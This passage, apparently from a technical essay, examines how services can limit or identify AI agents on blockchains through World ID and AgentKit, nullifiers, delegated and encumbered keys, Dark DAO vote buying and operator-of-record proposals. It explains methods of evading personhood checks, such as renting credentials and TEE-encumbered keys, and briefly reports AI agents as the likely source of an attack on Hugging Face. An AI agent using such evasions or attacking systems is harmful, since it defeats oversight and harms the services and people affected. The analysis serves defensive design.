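That promise covers only the accounts inside the TEE. Thirty-four minutes after the developers announced tee_hee_he, someone created a token called $TEE. Phala denied that the agent or its creators were behind it, and Nous Research said the experiment had no connection with any token. The attestation couldn't confirm either statement, because any of the developers could have created a token from a different address.

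Someone who collects airdrops with a thousand agents has no reason to attest to any of them, so a project can't find the agents by asking for attestation quotes. It can't use quotes to count operators either, because one operator could rent a thousand sealed machines, each with its own key and a valid quote.

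## World ID and agents backed by a verified human

Proof of personhood is evidence that a credential belongs to one real and unique human, without necessarily naming that human. It relies on the fact that an operator has only one pair of eyes, even if they can rent a thousand sealed machines.

Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* distinguishes between proving that a user is human, that they are a unique human, and that they are a specific person. A CAPTCHA tests only whether a user is human, since one person can solve many of them. A poll with one vote per person must also check that each voter is a different person. Someone who wants to sue needs the defendant's name, which proof of personhood doesn't provide. *Personhood credentials* (2024) makes the general case for proof of personhood, arguing that AI lets deceivers run false identities on a much larger scale and that websites need a defence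 that preserves anonymity.

The best-known system is World ID, from World, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin. Some of World's documentation still uses the old name. World had verified nearly 18 million people by March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

### Enrolling with an iris scan

In World's original design, a person enrols like this:

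1. Their phone generates a random private key and calculates a public number from it, the identity commitment. The key stays on the phone, according to Worldcoin's *Overview*.
2. An Orb, a ball-shaped camera, photographs their irises, the coloured rings around the pupils.
3. Software turns the images into an iris code, a string of bits that describes the pattern of the iris.
4. The system compares this code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. Two codes from the same eye differ in few bits, while codes from different eyes differ in about half.
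5. If no earlier code is close enough to count as a match, the system adds the identity commitment to a public list of verified humans.

False matches become more likely as the list grows, because a newcomer's code has to differ from every code on it. If two strangers' codes matched by chance once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer to a list of 18 million would have a 1.8% chance of matching somebody and being unable to enrol. A stricter definition of a match would reduce false matches but let more people enrol twice.

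World redesigned World ID in April 2026. Each ID is now an account that can have keys on several devices, and its owner can replace a lost key, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

### Proving membership without giving a name

World App, the phone app, produces a zero-knowledge proof so that people don't have to identify themselves by their entry on the list. If they did, websites could compare records and follow them from one site to another. According to Worldcoin's *Zero knowledge proofs*, the proof shows that the person is on the list and hasn't already done the same thing in the same context. It can also carry a message, called the signal, which nobody can change without invalidating the proof.

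The app proves membership with a Merkle tree. Software hashes the list's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, represents the whole list. Someone with the private key for an entry can prove that hashing upward from it leads to the root, without revealing which entry it is. A list of 18 million entries needs only 25 rounds of hashing, since 25 rounds can cover 2^25, or about 34 million, entries.

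To detect repeats, the proof includes a number called a nullifier. In simplified form:

nullifier = H(private key, service, action)

Here H is a hash function. Someone who tries to vote twice in one poll produces the same nullifier both times, so the polling site can reject the second vote. At a different site, the same person's nullifier is an unrelated number, so the two sites can't use nullifiers to tell that they are dealing with the same person.

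A site can allow several uses per person by numbering the actions. If it accepts "booking 1", "booking 2" and "booking 3", each person can produce at most three valid nullifiers. World ID's *Crate world_id_primitives* also describes a "session nullifier", which doesn't guarantee uniqueness, so a site that used it to count people could count one person many times.

### Linking an agent's wallet to a person

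An AI agent has no iris to scan, so a person has to vouch for it. In March 2026, World released a beta of AgentKit, software for doing this. Snow (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that World, a company built on protecting humans from bots, was now helping bots "borrow a person's humanity".

According to Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, a developer registers an agent by running a command with the agent's wallet address and then approving the request in World App. A server submits the registration to AgentBook, a smart contract on World's own blockchain, World Chain. AgentBook links the wallet to a number called a `humanId`, which stands for the person without naming them. Each wallet needs only one registration. A person can register many wallets, all with the same `humanId`.

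An entry in AgentBook is therefore better evidence than one in the ERC-8004 registry, where anyone can declare anything from as many addresses as they like.

In June 2026 World added a way to connect assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, the user links their World ID to a service called ToolRouter and gives the agent an API key, which is a password for software. Anyone who has a copy of an API key can use it, as with a private key.

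### What a website receives

Websites can combine AgentKit with x402, a payment system that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed. The name comes from 402, the web server code for "Payment Required". When an agent requests data, the server replies with this code and a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment, often in USDC. With AgentKit, the server's reply also contains a challenge that the agent can sign to get free or cheaper access.

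Exa, a search service, gives each verified human 100 free requests a month. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* and Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent*, a set of instructions for the agents themselves, describe the exchange:

1. The agent sends a search request without an account or a payment.
2. Exa replies with code 402, a price and a challenge. The challenge contains Exa's web domain, a fresh random string and the time.
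3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's key and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets the `humanId`.
5. If that human still has free requests this month, Exa returns the search results. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

The challenge names Exa's domain, so the signature doesn't work at another site. The random string and a time limit (five minutes by default) prevent anyone from replaying the signature later. Exa counts search requests and page-content requests separately, so the allowance may be 100 of each.

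Other services can give human-backed agents unlimited free access or a discount. To get a discount, the agent sends the signature and the reduced payment together.

The website learns the wallet's address and the `humanId`, but not the person's name. A `humanId` still seems less private than an ordinary nullifier. Exa looks it up from the wallet's address alone, so another site that looked up the same wallet would presumably get the same number. AgentBook is also a public contract, so anyone could check whether two registered wallets have the same person behind them, which is bad for privacy but very useful as an operator-identity check.

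### Forty agents and three bookings

Suppose a restaurant site allows three bookings per human, and one person has 40 agents trying to get tables for Saturday. The person has registered all 40 wallets, so AgentBook returns the same `humanId` for each. Agents 12, 3 and 31 each book a table, and the site records three bookings for that human. When agent 8 asks for a table, the site refuses because its human already has three bookings, even though its own wallet has never booked anything.

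The result depends on what the site counts and on how many World IDs the agents can use:

| Site's limit | World IDs behind the 40 agents | Most tables they can book |
|---|---|---|
| Three per wallet | Any number | 120 |
| Three per human | 1 | 3 |
| Three per human | 40, borrowed from other people | 120 |

The site has to check the count and increase it in a single step. If it increased the count a moment later, all 40 agents could request bookings at once and all pass the check while the count was still zero.

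A World spokesperson, quoted on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, said a platform could let someone run several agents while still enforcing limits per person. Another article on the site gives the example of a service that issues each verified human one phone number for all of that person's agents to share.

The restaurant site would also have to turn unregistered agents away instead of letting them pay. When an AgentKit check fails, Exa treats the request as an ordinary one and asks for USDC, which suits a search service because it earns more from extra requests. A restaurant that did the same would let anyone with enough money book every table. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer similarly says that payments can't enforce uniqueness by themselves and that ticket sales need both a price and proof of a human.

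### Priority blockspace for humans

World Chain also gives verified people an advantage when they send transactions. Its block builder, the software that chooses and orders the transactions in each block, reserves part of the block for them, whatever fees bots offer. This rule is called priority blockspace for humans (PBH). The chain remains open to everyone, according to World Chain, but other senders have to compete for the rest of the space.

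If the 50-dollar swap took place on World Chain, a verified person could send it with priority. World Chain's *PBH tx lifecycle* describes how:

1. The person's software prepares the transaction and calculates its hash.
2. It creates a World ID proof with that hash as the signal. The proof's context consists of a version number, the month and a counter, such as 0, October 2026 and 7.
3. The builder checks the transaction and then the proof, including whether the counter is within the monthly limit. The document gives 50 transactions a month as an example.

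Each value of the counter produces a different nullifier, and the builder can refuse any nullifier it has seen before. A person with a limit of 50 therefore has 50 usable nullifiers a month. The nullifiers look unrelated, so the builder can enforce the limit without learning which transactions came from the same person, unless the sender's address reveals this.

The limit applies only to priority. A verified person can send any number of ordinary transactions, and so can a bot.

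A script can use a verified person's allowance if it can get proofs from that person's World ID, because the block builder doesn't check whether a person or software chose the transaction. Software already handles much of the transaction process for ordinary users. World Chain handles over 35 million ERC-4337 requests a month, nearly all from World App, according to Alchemy, which helps run the chain.

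A trading bot that traded every two seconds, as some on Solana do, would use up fifty priority transactions in 100 seconds. But fifty would be plenty for a script to claim an airdrop or buy a scarce token in the first minute of its sale.

### What the credential leaves open

An entry in AgentBook proves that someone used a unique enrolled person's World ID to authorise a wallet. That person may have had nothing to do with the wallet's later transactions. The entry, like one in the ERC-8004 registry, doesn't show whether an AI agent, a script or the owner made the 50-dollar swap.

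PBH is more specific, because each proof covers one exact transaction. The proof still doesn't show that the person read or chose that transaction, since the app could have prepared both the transaction and the proof.

Worldcoin's *Human in the loop* describes a separate tool that lets an agent pause partway through a task until a verified human approves the next step. This would move the swap from the "agent alone" case to "agent with approval", but blind signing would still be possible.

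The owner could also give away the agent's key after registration, and whoever has it can use up the owner's free requests. Exa would not detect this, because it requires a new signature from the wallet at each visit but not a new proof from the person.

### Buying and renting credentials

The person who enrolled may no longer control the World ID. Black-market traders allegedly persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs for cash, along with the WLD tokens that World gives out, according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. The allegations don't show how common such sales are.

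Idena, a proof-of-personhood network that tests its users with puzzles instead of scanning them, provides better evidence. Users could earn $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks. Organisers began to control other people's accounts and take the rewards. By May 2022, 23 organisers, less than 0.6% of the separate parties in the network, controlled at least 40% of its accounts and almost half of the rewards. An account could have a real, unique human behind it and still act on an organiser's instructions.

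*Humanness in the age of AI*, a post by World's engineers, accepts that people could use their credentials to authenticate bots, but argues that the scale would be very limited because 1,000 bot accounts would require 1,000 humans willing to keep verifying them. Finding those people is harder than creating 1,000 free addresses, but Idena's experience suggests that organisers can do it for quite small rewards, and many schemes need far fewer than 1,000 people. In the restaurant example, 40 World IDs are enough to book 120 tables. If holders rented them out for 10 dollars each and the tables resold at a profit of 20 dollars each, the organiser would spend 400 dollars and earn 2,400.

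World's main countermeasure is face authentication. The Orb's images stay on the user's phone, which can compare them with a new picture of whoever is using it. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* says this kind of authentication plays a critical role in preventing sale and theft, but leaves each service to decide whether to require it. Services have a reason not to require it, because every extra check puts off some honest users.

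Face authentication should work well against outright sale, because a buyer in another country would fail it. It works less well against renting, because an enrolled person can keep the phone, take a picture whenever the organiser asks, and collect a fee each time. The organiser then has to keep paying and stay in touch, which makes the scheme more expensive but not impossible. The check also does nothing when a registered agent visits a website, because the agent only signs with its wallet.

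World ID's new accounts should discourage people from buying accounts, because a seller could recover an account after selling it. But an account can also have several keys, so an owner might be able to rent it out by adding the customer's device.

### Privacy, exclusion and central control

Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (2025) objects that a leak of iris data could affect people for life, because they can't replace their irises as they would a stolen password. It also criticises World for recruiting its early users in poor communities, in some places with the help of bribed officials.

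World replies that the iris plays no part once someone has enrolled. The zero-knowledge proofs don't contain it, and WorldDAO says that under a policy called Personal Custody, the user's own device holds the images and the iris code. The proofs seem to be a strong point. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, a cryptographer who looked for privacy risks found fewer red flags than he expected. But to recognise someone who tries to enrol twice, World must keep something to compare the new iris with, so some data derived from every enrolled person's iris has to exist outside their phones, even if nobody can read it in that form.

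Regulators have not fully accepted the reply. In December 2024, a German regulator found that World didn't comply with GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Biometric Update. The Defiant reports a Kenyan court ruling against the company and a Spanish order to delete data.

Websites could also link a person's activities even if no biometric data leaked. In Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*, a speaker named Duffy calls this "latent surveillance" and argues that technical protection needs legal protection as well. Patel, who leads World ID, said the ideal system would be open to everyone, fast, private and secure. This description doesn't explain how AgentKit would avoid such links if every site sees the same `humanId`.

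Many people can't get a World ID because they have no Orb nearby. The 18 million people who have one are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that admitted only their agents would exclude almost everyone. World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), and is trying to change that by partnering with companies such as Zoom, Tinder and Shopify. Until it succeeds, AgentKit is better suited to offering extras, such as free searches, than to deciding who may use a service.

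The system also depends heavily on the Orb and its maker. If someone could make an Orb approve people who didn't exist, each invented person would get a valid World ID. These identities would be hard to find because the zero-knowledge proofs hide which entry on the list someone is using. World plans to decentralise the system's governance over time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, mentions this plan in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), but lists risks that critics see in proof of personhood generally, including coercion by authoritarian governments. Better governance of the Orb wouldn't prevent a government from forcing people to enrol and then to use their credentials as it wishes.

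### Why agents can't enrol for themselves

World can count people because nobody can copy a body. An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory and keys. These are all data, which its operator can copy in minutes. The two copies would give the same answers to any test, as they did in Suzuki's experiment.

Requiring agents to differ from each other wouldn't help, because an operator could change one sentence in each copy's instructions. It would also be hard to recognise an agent that had already enrolled. A person's iris stays much the same for decades, but an operator could replace an agent's model and instructions within a day. Whether it would still be the same agent is partly a matter of definition, so an operator who wanted a second vote could claim that it was a new agent.

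A service that wants to ration something among agents therefore has to count something scarce instead of the agents themselves. It could count processors, which cost money to rent, or require a deposit, or count the people who vouch for the agents, as AgentKit does. None of these methods shows how many agents there are. The restaurant site in the example can enforce its limit of three bookings without knowing whether the person has 40 agents or one agent with 40 wallets.

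## Agents that act through a human's key

Some rules, such as limiting a vote to verified humans, try to exclude AI agents altogether. Each voter proves that they are a unique person, then signs a ballot with their own key. But a voter can ask an agent how to vote, copy its answer onto the ballot and sign. The agent needs no address, key or registry entry, so the checks can't detect it. They still correctly establish that the voter is a real person, voted only once and signed the ballot.

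This gets around all the checks described so far, since the only account and history they can examine belong to a real person.

### Four ways to lend a key

In the simplest arrangement, the agent proposes each transaction and the person approves it by signing, as in the "agent with approval" version of the 50-dollar swap. The arrangement also includes cases where the person copies an agent's answer by hand.

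With a standing permission, a person doesn't have to approve every transaction. The owner of a smart account, meaning one that runs contract code, can create a session key, a second key that works only within limits enforced by that code. Xia and colleagues model this check as a function that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". The state is included because the result can depend on earlier spending and the date. Suppose an owner lets a session key spend up to 50 USDC a day on one exchange until the end of 31 October. A swap of 30 USDC on the morning of 30 October succeeds. The same swap that afternoon fails because it would bring the day's total to 60 USDC. It would succeed on 31 October, but fail in November because the permission would have expired.

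An owner can also give the agent's operator a copy of the main private key. Alqithami contrasts this with a permission the owner can revoke. The owner can't take back a copied key, so if they change their mind, they have to move to a new account. Moving ether is easy, but moving a membership or credential tied to the old address can be difficult.

The fourth arrangement, key encumbrance, limits or shares the use of a private key in a way outsiders can't see. A TEE, the sealed hardware described earlier, might hold the key and let the owner spend the account's money but let someone else decide how it votes. Several computers that each hold a share of the key could enforce similar rules.

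| Arrangement | Who or what can sign | Can the person overrule the agent? | What the blockchain may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each transaction | The person | Yes, by refusing to sign | Nothing |
| Session key | The person, and the agent within its limits | Yes, by cancelling the session key | That a second key exists, but not who has it |
| Shared key | The person and the operator | Only by moving to a new account | Nothing |
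| Encumbered key | The hardware or computers that hold the key | Only where the policy allows it | No direct trace |

A voting contract could try to refuse ballots signed with session keys, since these are the easiest to notice, but this would exclude people who keep a session key on their phone and lock the main key away for safety. It would also encourage people to give their agents their main keys instead, which is far more dangerous.

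### Delegation that the rules allow

Letting an agent act through one's key is usually legitimate. A shopper may want an agent to find a cheap flight, and most airlines don't care who chose the flight as long as they are paid.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a way to make such delegation explicit. The user signs a digital grant, called a capability token, that identifies one agent and specifies what it may do, how much it may spend and when its authority ends. The agent can pass on part of this authority to another agent, but never more than it has.

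In their example, someone in Los Angeles plans a trip to Paris for two and gives a coordinating agent a budget of 5,000 dollars. The coordinator lets a flight agent hold tickets worth up to 1,500 dollars and lets other agents hold hotel rooms and restaurant tables, but none of them can pay yet. When the user approves the plan, the coordinator cancels the first grants and issues new ones that allow exact payments. The airline can follow the chain of grants back to the user and check that each is no broader than the one before. If the user cancels the coordinator's grant, every grant that depends on it fails too.

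The airline has to check online whether anyone has cancelled a grant, which slows each booking a little. Subramanian and Sengupta accept that delay because the check makes an emergency stop possible.

The scheme shows a service which agent it is dealing with and whose authority the agent has, but only when the user chooses to declare the agent. Someone who wants to hide an agent can pay from their own wallet and present no grant.

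A blockchain record doesn't show whether delegation to an agent was permitted. One voter with poor eyesight might use an agent to read the proposals aloud and fill in the ballot. Another might take money to sign whatever an agent chooses. If both vote yes, both ballots record the same choice with a valid signature.

Anyone who writes a rule against agents also has to decide what it forbids. A voter who reads an agent's arguments and agrees with them has arguably made their own decision, unlike one who signs without reading. But people also copy voting recommendations from parties and friends, so anyone who bans copying agents would have to explain why copying a friend is acceptable.

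### Why the record can't identify the decider

The problem has a simple formal statement. Let T be everything the blockchain records about a transaction. Compare two cases:

- In case H, a person chooses an action and signs it.
- In case A, an agent chooses the same action, and the person relays it exactly, using the same wallet and settings at the same time.

If the relay is exact, T is what it would have been had the person made the choice:

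T(H) = T(A)

A test that uses only the blockchain is a function that takes T and returns "human" or "agent". Because T(H) = T(A), the test gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

A test that returns a probability can't tell the two cases apart either. If it flags the record in case A 90% of the time, it also flags the identical record in case H 90% of the time. More computing power won't help, because the missing information isn't in T. Some wallets add randomness to their signatures, so the same person signing twice produces different records. But in both cases the randomness comes from the wallet and doesn't depend on who chose.

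T can also stand for a person's whole history, if they relayed every one of the agent's choices exactly. It can even include what a website records, if the person types the agent's answers by hand. A chat log on the person's phone or an AI company's server might show that an agent was involved, but a voting site normally can't see that log.

The argument doesn't cover inexact relays. An agent with a session key that trades every few seconds all night will leave a different history from its owner's, and a classifier may detect the difference. Even if every relay is exact, agents and people may tend to make different choices, which could produce a statistical pattern over many transactions. A classifier could use that pattern to estimate the odds that an agent chose a particular transaction, but the pattern wouldn't prove who chose it.

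### A vote among 100 verified people

Suppose 100 verified people have one vote each on a proposal. Thirty of them submit the same agent's choice, which is yes. The other 70 decide for themselves, and 40% of them vote yes.

| Voters | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 70 who decide for themselves | 28 | 42 |
| 30 who relay the agent's choice | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 42 |

The proposal passes, but it would have lost by 60 votes to 40 if the 30 had decided for themselves and split like the others. All 100 votes are still valid, because each came from a different person who was entitled to vote.

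Suppose an analyst knows that exactly 30 people relayed a yes. Each of the 58 yes votes then has a 30/58 chance, or about 52%, of having been relayed. That doesn't help the analyst much, because throwing out every yes vote would also discard 28 that people had chosen themselves.

More votes would make the group easier to detect. If the same 30 people voted identically 20 times in a row, chance would be a very poor explanation, because even two people tossing coins would match all 20 times only about once in a million. But members of a political party might vote together just as reliably, and one of the 30 might have thought hard about a particular proposal and happened to agree with the agent.

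The personhood check still limits the agent's power. It can control only as many votes as it has people willing to relay its choice. Without the check, an operator could turn the 60–40 defeat into a win of 61 to 60 by adding 21 fake voters, at a cost of perhaps a few cents each. With the check, the operator has to recruit real voters. If it recruits k of the 100 and 40% of the rest vote yes, the expected number of yes votes is

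k + 0.4 × (100 − k) = 40 + 0.6k

This exceeds 50 once k reaches 17. If each recruit wants 10 dollars, the win costs 170 dollars.

The check therefore puts a price on influence but doesn't identify who decides how to vote. The price applies only when people need to be paid to relay an agent's choices. Many might do so for free to avoid reading proposals, and some already pay for an assistant that could make those choices. If a popular assistant gave all its users the same advice, it could control far more than 17 votes in every 100 without recruiting anyone.

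### Dark DAOs

Research on hidden control of keys began several years before AI agents became common, with studies of people selling votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that makes decisions by voting through smart contracts, usually with one vote per token.

In *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Hacking Distributed, 2018), Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels argued that blockchains remove the usual obstacles to buying votes. In a political election, the buyer risks prosecution and can't see how the seller voted, while the seller has no guarantee of payment. On a blockchain, both can use addresses that don't reveal their identities, the ballot is often public, and a smart contract can pay the seller automatically.

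They wrote a working contract to demonstrate this on CarbonVote, a poll that weighted each vote by the voter's ether. Participants lock their ether in the contract, which votes yes with all of it and later returns it with a bribe. Such a scheme is fairly easy to notice, and outsiders can probably count the bought votes after the poll.

In the hidden version, the seller runs a wallet inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of hardware. The wallet lets the seller spend their money as usual but casts their votes as the buyer wants, and remote attestation proves this to the buyer. The buyer's software also runs in a TEE and proves to the seller that it will pay. The seller can withdraw their money and leave, but then they lose the payment.

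The researchers called this kind of organisation a Dark DAO because perhaps nobody, not even its creator, could tell how many members it had or how much money they had pledged. It could stay inactive until enough people joined, so a failed attempt might never become known.

Checking voters' identities doesn't stop vote buying, because the sellers can all be real, unique people. Ordinary secret ballots don't stop it either. Cryptographers have designed voting systems that give voters no receipt to show a buyer, and stronger ones that resist coercion. These stronger systems rely on a trusted party or a special procedure to create the voters' keys. On an open blockchain, people create their own keys, and a seller can do so inside hardware that the buyer trusts. The buyer then needs no receipt, because the hardware guarantees the vote.

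One vote rarely changes the result, so a small voter seems to lose nothing by joining and taking the bribe. This is a problem for DAOs that try to spread power among many members, because each member then has less reason to refuse.

Dark DAOs depend on hardware attestations, which can be forged, as described earlier. A seller with a forged attestation could pretend to run the required wallet, collect the bribe and still vote freely. In 2018 the scheme also needed a licence from Intel, which was unlikely to grant one for malicious software.

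Dark DAOs are a more realistic threat now than they were in 2018. Griff Green of Giveth, a charity built on Ethereum, told reporters then that one probably didn't exist yet because there were hardly any ordinary DAOs, according to CoinDesk's *The 'Dark DAO' Threat*. His objection was reasonable at the time, but DAOs have since become common, and researchers have built a working Dark DAO prototype on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that uses TEEs to keep contract data private. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* compares several services that facilitate vote buying, including LobbyFi and Event Horizon.

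These services show that vote buying has a market, but not that anyone has used a hidden cartel in a real vote. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because such cartels are designed to avoid discovery.

An AI agent could take the buyer's place and decide how all the members vote. Outsiders would still see ballots from real people, as in the example of the 100 voters. Unlike the 30 people in that example, who could have ignored the agent at the last moment, members of a Dark DAO could not vote against its instructions without leaving.

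### Renting out an account

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from votes to whole accounts in *Liquefaction*. They built a wallet platform to challenge the basic assumption that a single person or organisation controls each cryptocurrency private key. The platform uses TEEs to encumber keys, so several people can have different rights over one account. An owner might rent the account's vote to one customer and its place in an airdrop to another, while keeping the money in it.

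The platform leaves no direct trace on the blockchain. When a customer uses the account, the transaction has an ordinary signature from the account's usual key. Timing or movements of money might still raise suspicion, but they wouldn't show what the policy was.

Austgen and colleagues used the platform to build a working Dark DAO and also tested it with a soulbound token. Such a token can't move to another address, so a project might use one to show that someone has passed a course or belongs to a club. Encumbrance gets around this restriction by leaving the token where it is and renting out the account. The researchers concluded that limiting each person to one account isn't enough, because a verified person can rent out that account.

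A customer can rely on the arrangement only if no copy of the key exists outside the TEE, so a careful customer would insist on a key generated inside it, as tee_hee_he's was. Keeping the key inside the TEE can stop a person from controlling their own account, just as it stopped the developers from controlling their agent.

### Proving free use of a key

The main technical countermeasure is a way to prove that a key isn't encumbered, described in *Complete Knowledge* (2023) by Kelkar and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Liquefaction. An ordinary signature can't show that a key is unencumbered, because a TEE can sign without letting anybody see the key.

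*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that ordinary proofs of knowledge have the same weakness. Cryptographers say a prover "knows" a secret if some procedure could extract it from the prover. But the prover may be a TEE or a group of computers, so there may be no single person who has the secret in readable form.

A standard proof of knowledge shows how extraction works. The prover, who has a private key x, picks a random number r and commits to it without revealing it. The verifier sends a challenge c, and the prover answers with

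s = r + cx

One answer doesn't reveal x because the verifier doesn't know r. Two answers with the same r but different challenges do reveal it:

x = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂)

For example, if x is 7 and r is 20, the challenges 3 and 5 produce the answers 41 and 55. The answers differ by 14 and the challenges differ by 2, and 14 / 2 = 7, which is x. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value.

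To produce a proof of complete knowledge, the prover calculates a huge number of answers with the same r and hashes each one, looking for a hash with a rare property, such as a long run of zeros. The prover publishes only the successful answer, which doesn't reveal the key, x. But anyone who can read two of the answers on the machine that does the hashing can calculate x.

The design assumes that sealed hardware, or a group of computers that each hold a share of the key, could do only a fraction of the hashing, so the prover must do the rest on a machine whose inputs are readable. Kelkar and colleagues suggested using old Bitcoin mining machines, which hash extremely fast.

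Suppose such a machine calculates ten trillion hashes a second and a sealed processor calculates ten million. A proof that takes the machine one minute would take the processor almost two years. A thousand sealed processors could finish in about 17 hours, so a verifier would want a short deadline. The protection depends on how much hardware an attacker can afford.

Few people have a mining machine, so the method is impractical for an ordinary vote. *Individual Cryptography* (2023), by Dziembowski and colleagues, relied on the same basic idea and needed the same hardware. D'Antona and colleagues tried to remove the need for it by making each hash the prover computes depend on the previous one.

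This particularly slows down a group of computers that share a key, because they have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. An ordinary computer that needed a millionth of a second per hash could do a million hashes in one second, while a group that needed a thousandth of a second to exchange messages for each hash would take about 17 minutes. A TEE doesn't have this delay, so the researchers also propose a version that needs a lot of memory throughout, to make the calculation harder for such sealed hardware. They claim only that their method has the potential to work on standard computers.

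Even a perfect proof of complete knowledge would rule out only one of the four ways to lend a key:

| Arrangement | Could someone prove complete knowledge of the main key? |
|---|---|
| Approval of each transaction | Yes, the person could |
| Session key | Yes, the person could |
| Shared key | Yes, either the person or the operator could |
| Encumbered key | No, if the assumptions about hardware hold |

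The proof shows that someone can use the key freely, but not how many people have a copy or whether the person who enrolled is one of them. A buyer who has the whole key could produce the proof alone. A voter who can use a key freely can also choose to do what an agent recommends, so all 30 voters in the example could pass.

Complete knowledge helps against vote buying because a seller who can use the key freely can take a bribe and still vote the other way. This works only if the ballot is secret. If votes are public, the buyer can wait until voting closes and pay only the sellers who voted as agreed, without encumbering any keys.

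### What the defences cost honest users

A service could require fresh biometric approval for every action, such as a face check on the user's phone. This is a serious obstacle to software that trades every two seconds, and it forces an organiser with 40 rented credentials to get 40 people in front of their phones. But the check proves only that someone was present, not that they made the decision. It also adds the same delay, say 20 seconds, whether a voter studied the proposal for an hour or copied an agent's answer. The check therefore works best where abuse requires many more actions per person than ordinary use does. In a vote where each person casts one ballot, it hinders abusers barely more than honest voters.

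Honest users would lose the convenience of standing permissions. Someone whose script buys ether every Monday would have to approve each purchase. People who can't or don't want to use the face check would need an alternative, and dishonest users could use it too.

Delays help when an agent has made a mistake or someone has stolen a key. If a large payment waits a day before it goes through, the owner has time to notice and cancel it. A waiting period between registering and voting also makes an organiser rent credentials for longer. But an agent can wait as easily as a person, and a one-day delay would make the 50-dollar swap almost useless to someone who wanted today's price.

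Limits per person are the most dependable defence because they work even when no one knows who made a decision. They cap the damage from each lent key, as the one-vote rule does in the example. However, they can block people with unusual but legitimate needs. With a limit of three restaurant bookings per human, someone organising a wedding weekend for guests in several hotels might use all three by Friday night. A service could grant exceptions, but dishonest users would ask for them too.

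A service could also punish key holders who relay an agent's choices, perhaps by taking a deposit or cancelling their credentials. To deter someone who earns b dollars from relaying and has a probability q of being caught, the penalty has to be more than b / q dollars. If the payment is 10 dollars and the service catches one relayer in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 dollars. Many honest people couldn't afford to risk a deposit that large.

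Enforcement is even harder because the blockchain provides no proof of the offence. The service would need a confession, leaked messages or an informer. If it relied on voting patterns instead, it would punish some people for agreeing with an agent. In the example, penalizing all 58 yes voters would punish 28 who had decided for themselves.

A more workable rule would hold people responsible for whatever their keys sign, regardless of who or what made the choice. The service would then only have to show that the transaction broke a rule or caused harm. Proposals for an agent to have a named operator of record also try to assign responsibility without settling who decided. But such a strict rule is harsh on victims of key theft, who would have to prove that someone else used their key, with the signature as evidence against them. The rule also works only when someone can identify the key holder.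 A service that has only an anonymous personhood credential can do little more than cancel it.

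## Naming a responsible operator

To do more than cancel an agent's credential, a service has to know who is responsible for the agent. Several proposals therefore try to link each agent to a responsible person or company, rather than determine whether a human or an agent made a transaction. They often call this party the operator, but the term can apply to several parties at once.

### Five parties behind one agent

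Suppose a retired teacher in Brazil subscribes to an agent that will keep a fifth of her savings in ether. A developer in Poland wrote the agent. It uses an American company's AI model, runs on a server in Singapore, and signs transactions through a Swiss wallet service that holds the private key. The agent then creates a worthless token and sells it to strangers.

| Party | Country | What it can change or stop | What it may not know |
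|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | United States | The model, and access to it | What the agent does with the model's answers |
| Agent's author | Poland | The agent's code and instructions | What the teacher asked for |
| Host | Singapore | The server | What the software is for |
| Key holder | Switzerland | Each signature | Why the agent wants it |
| Principal | Brazil | The goal and the money | How the agent works |

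If the operator is whoever runs the agent and can change or stop it, the Polish developer fits best, but each of the five could have stopped the sale. The buyers will want to find the party that caused their loss, and who that is depends on what went wrong. The developer may have written careless instructions, the wallet service may have let a thief use the key, or the teacher may have told the agent to make money however it liked. Gong treats this split responsibility as a risk in itself because it delays any remedy.

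A registry entry may add a sixth party, since the owner in an ERC-8004 entry is sometimes a platform. Xiong and colleagues found that the address of one such platform, Pieverse, received 478 agents' identities on BNB Smart Chain.

Even a company can take days to learn what its own agents did. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

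### A label for human or agent

*Operator-of-Record* (Aravind, 2026) proposes a standard way to record whether a human or an agent acted. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It covers wallets for digital credentials, such as a driving licence on a phone, rather than blockchain wallets, but both have the same problem.

When someone shows such a credential to a website, the wallet signs a proof with a key tied to the credential. The proof shows only that the signer controls the key. Wallets usually ask for a PIN, fingerprint or face scan first, so websites treat the proof as evidence that a person saw and approved the request, although the protocols don't require a person to do either. According to Aravind, an agent that operates the wallet can complete the same unlocking step and produce an identical proof. This is the T(H)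 = T(A) problem from the previous section, applied to credentials.

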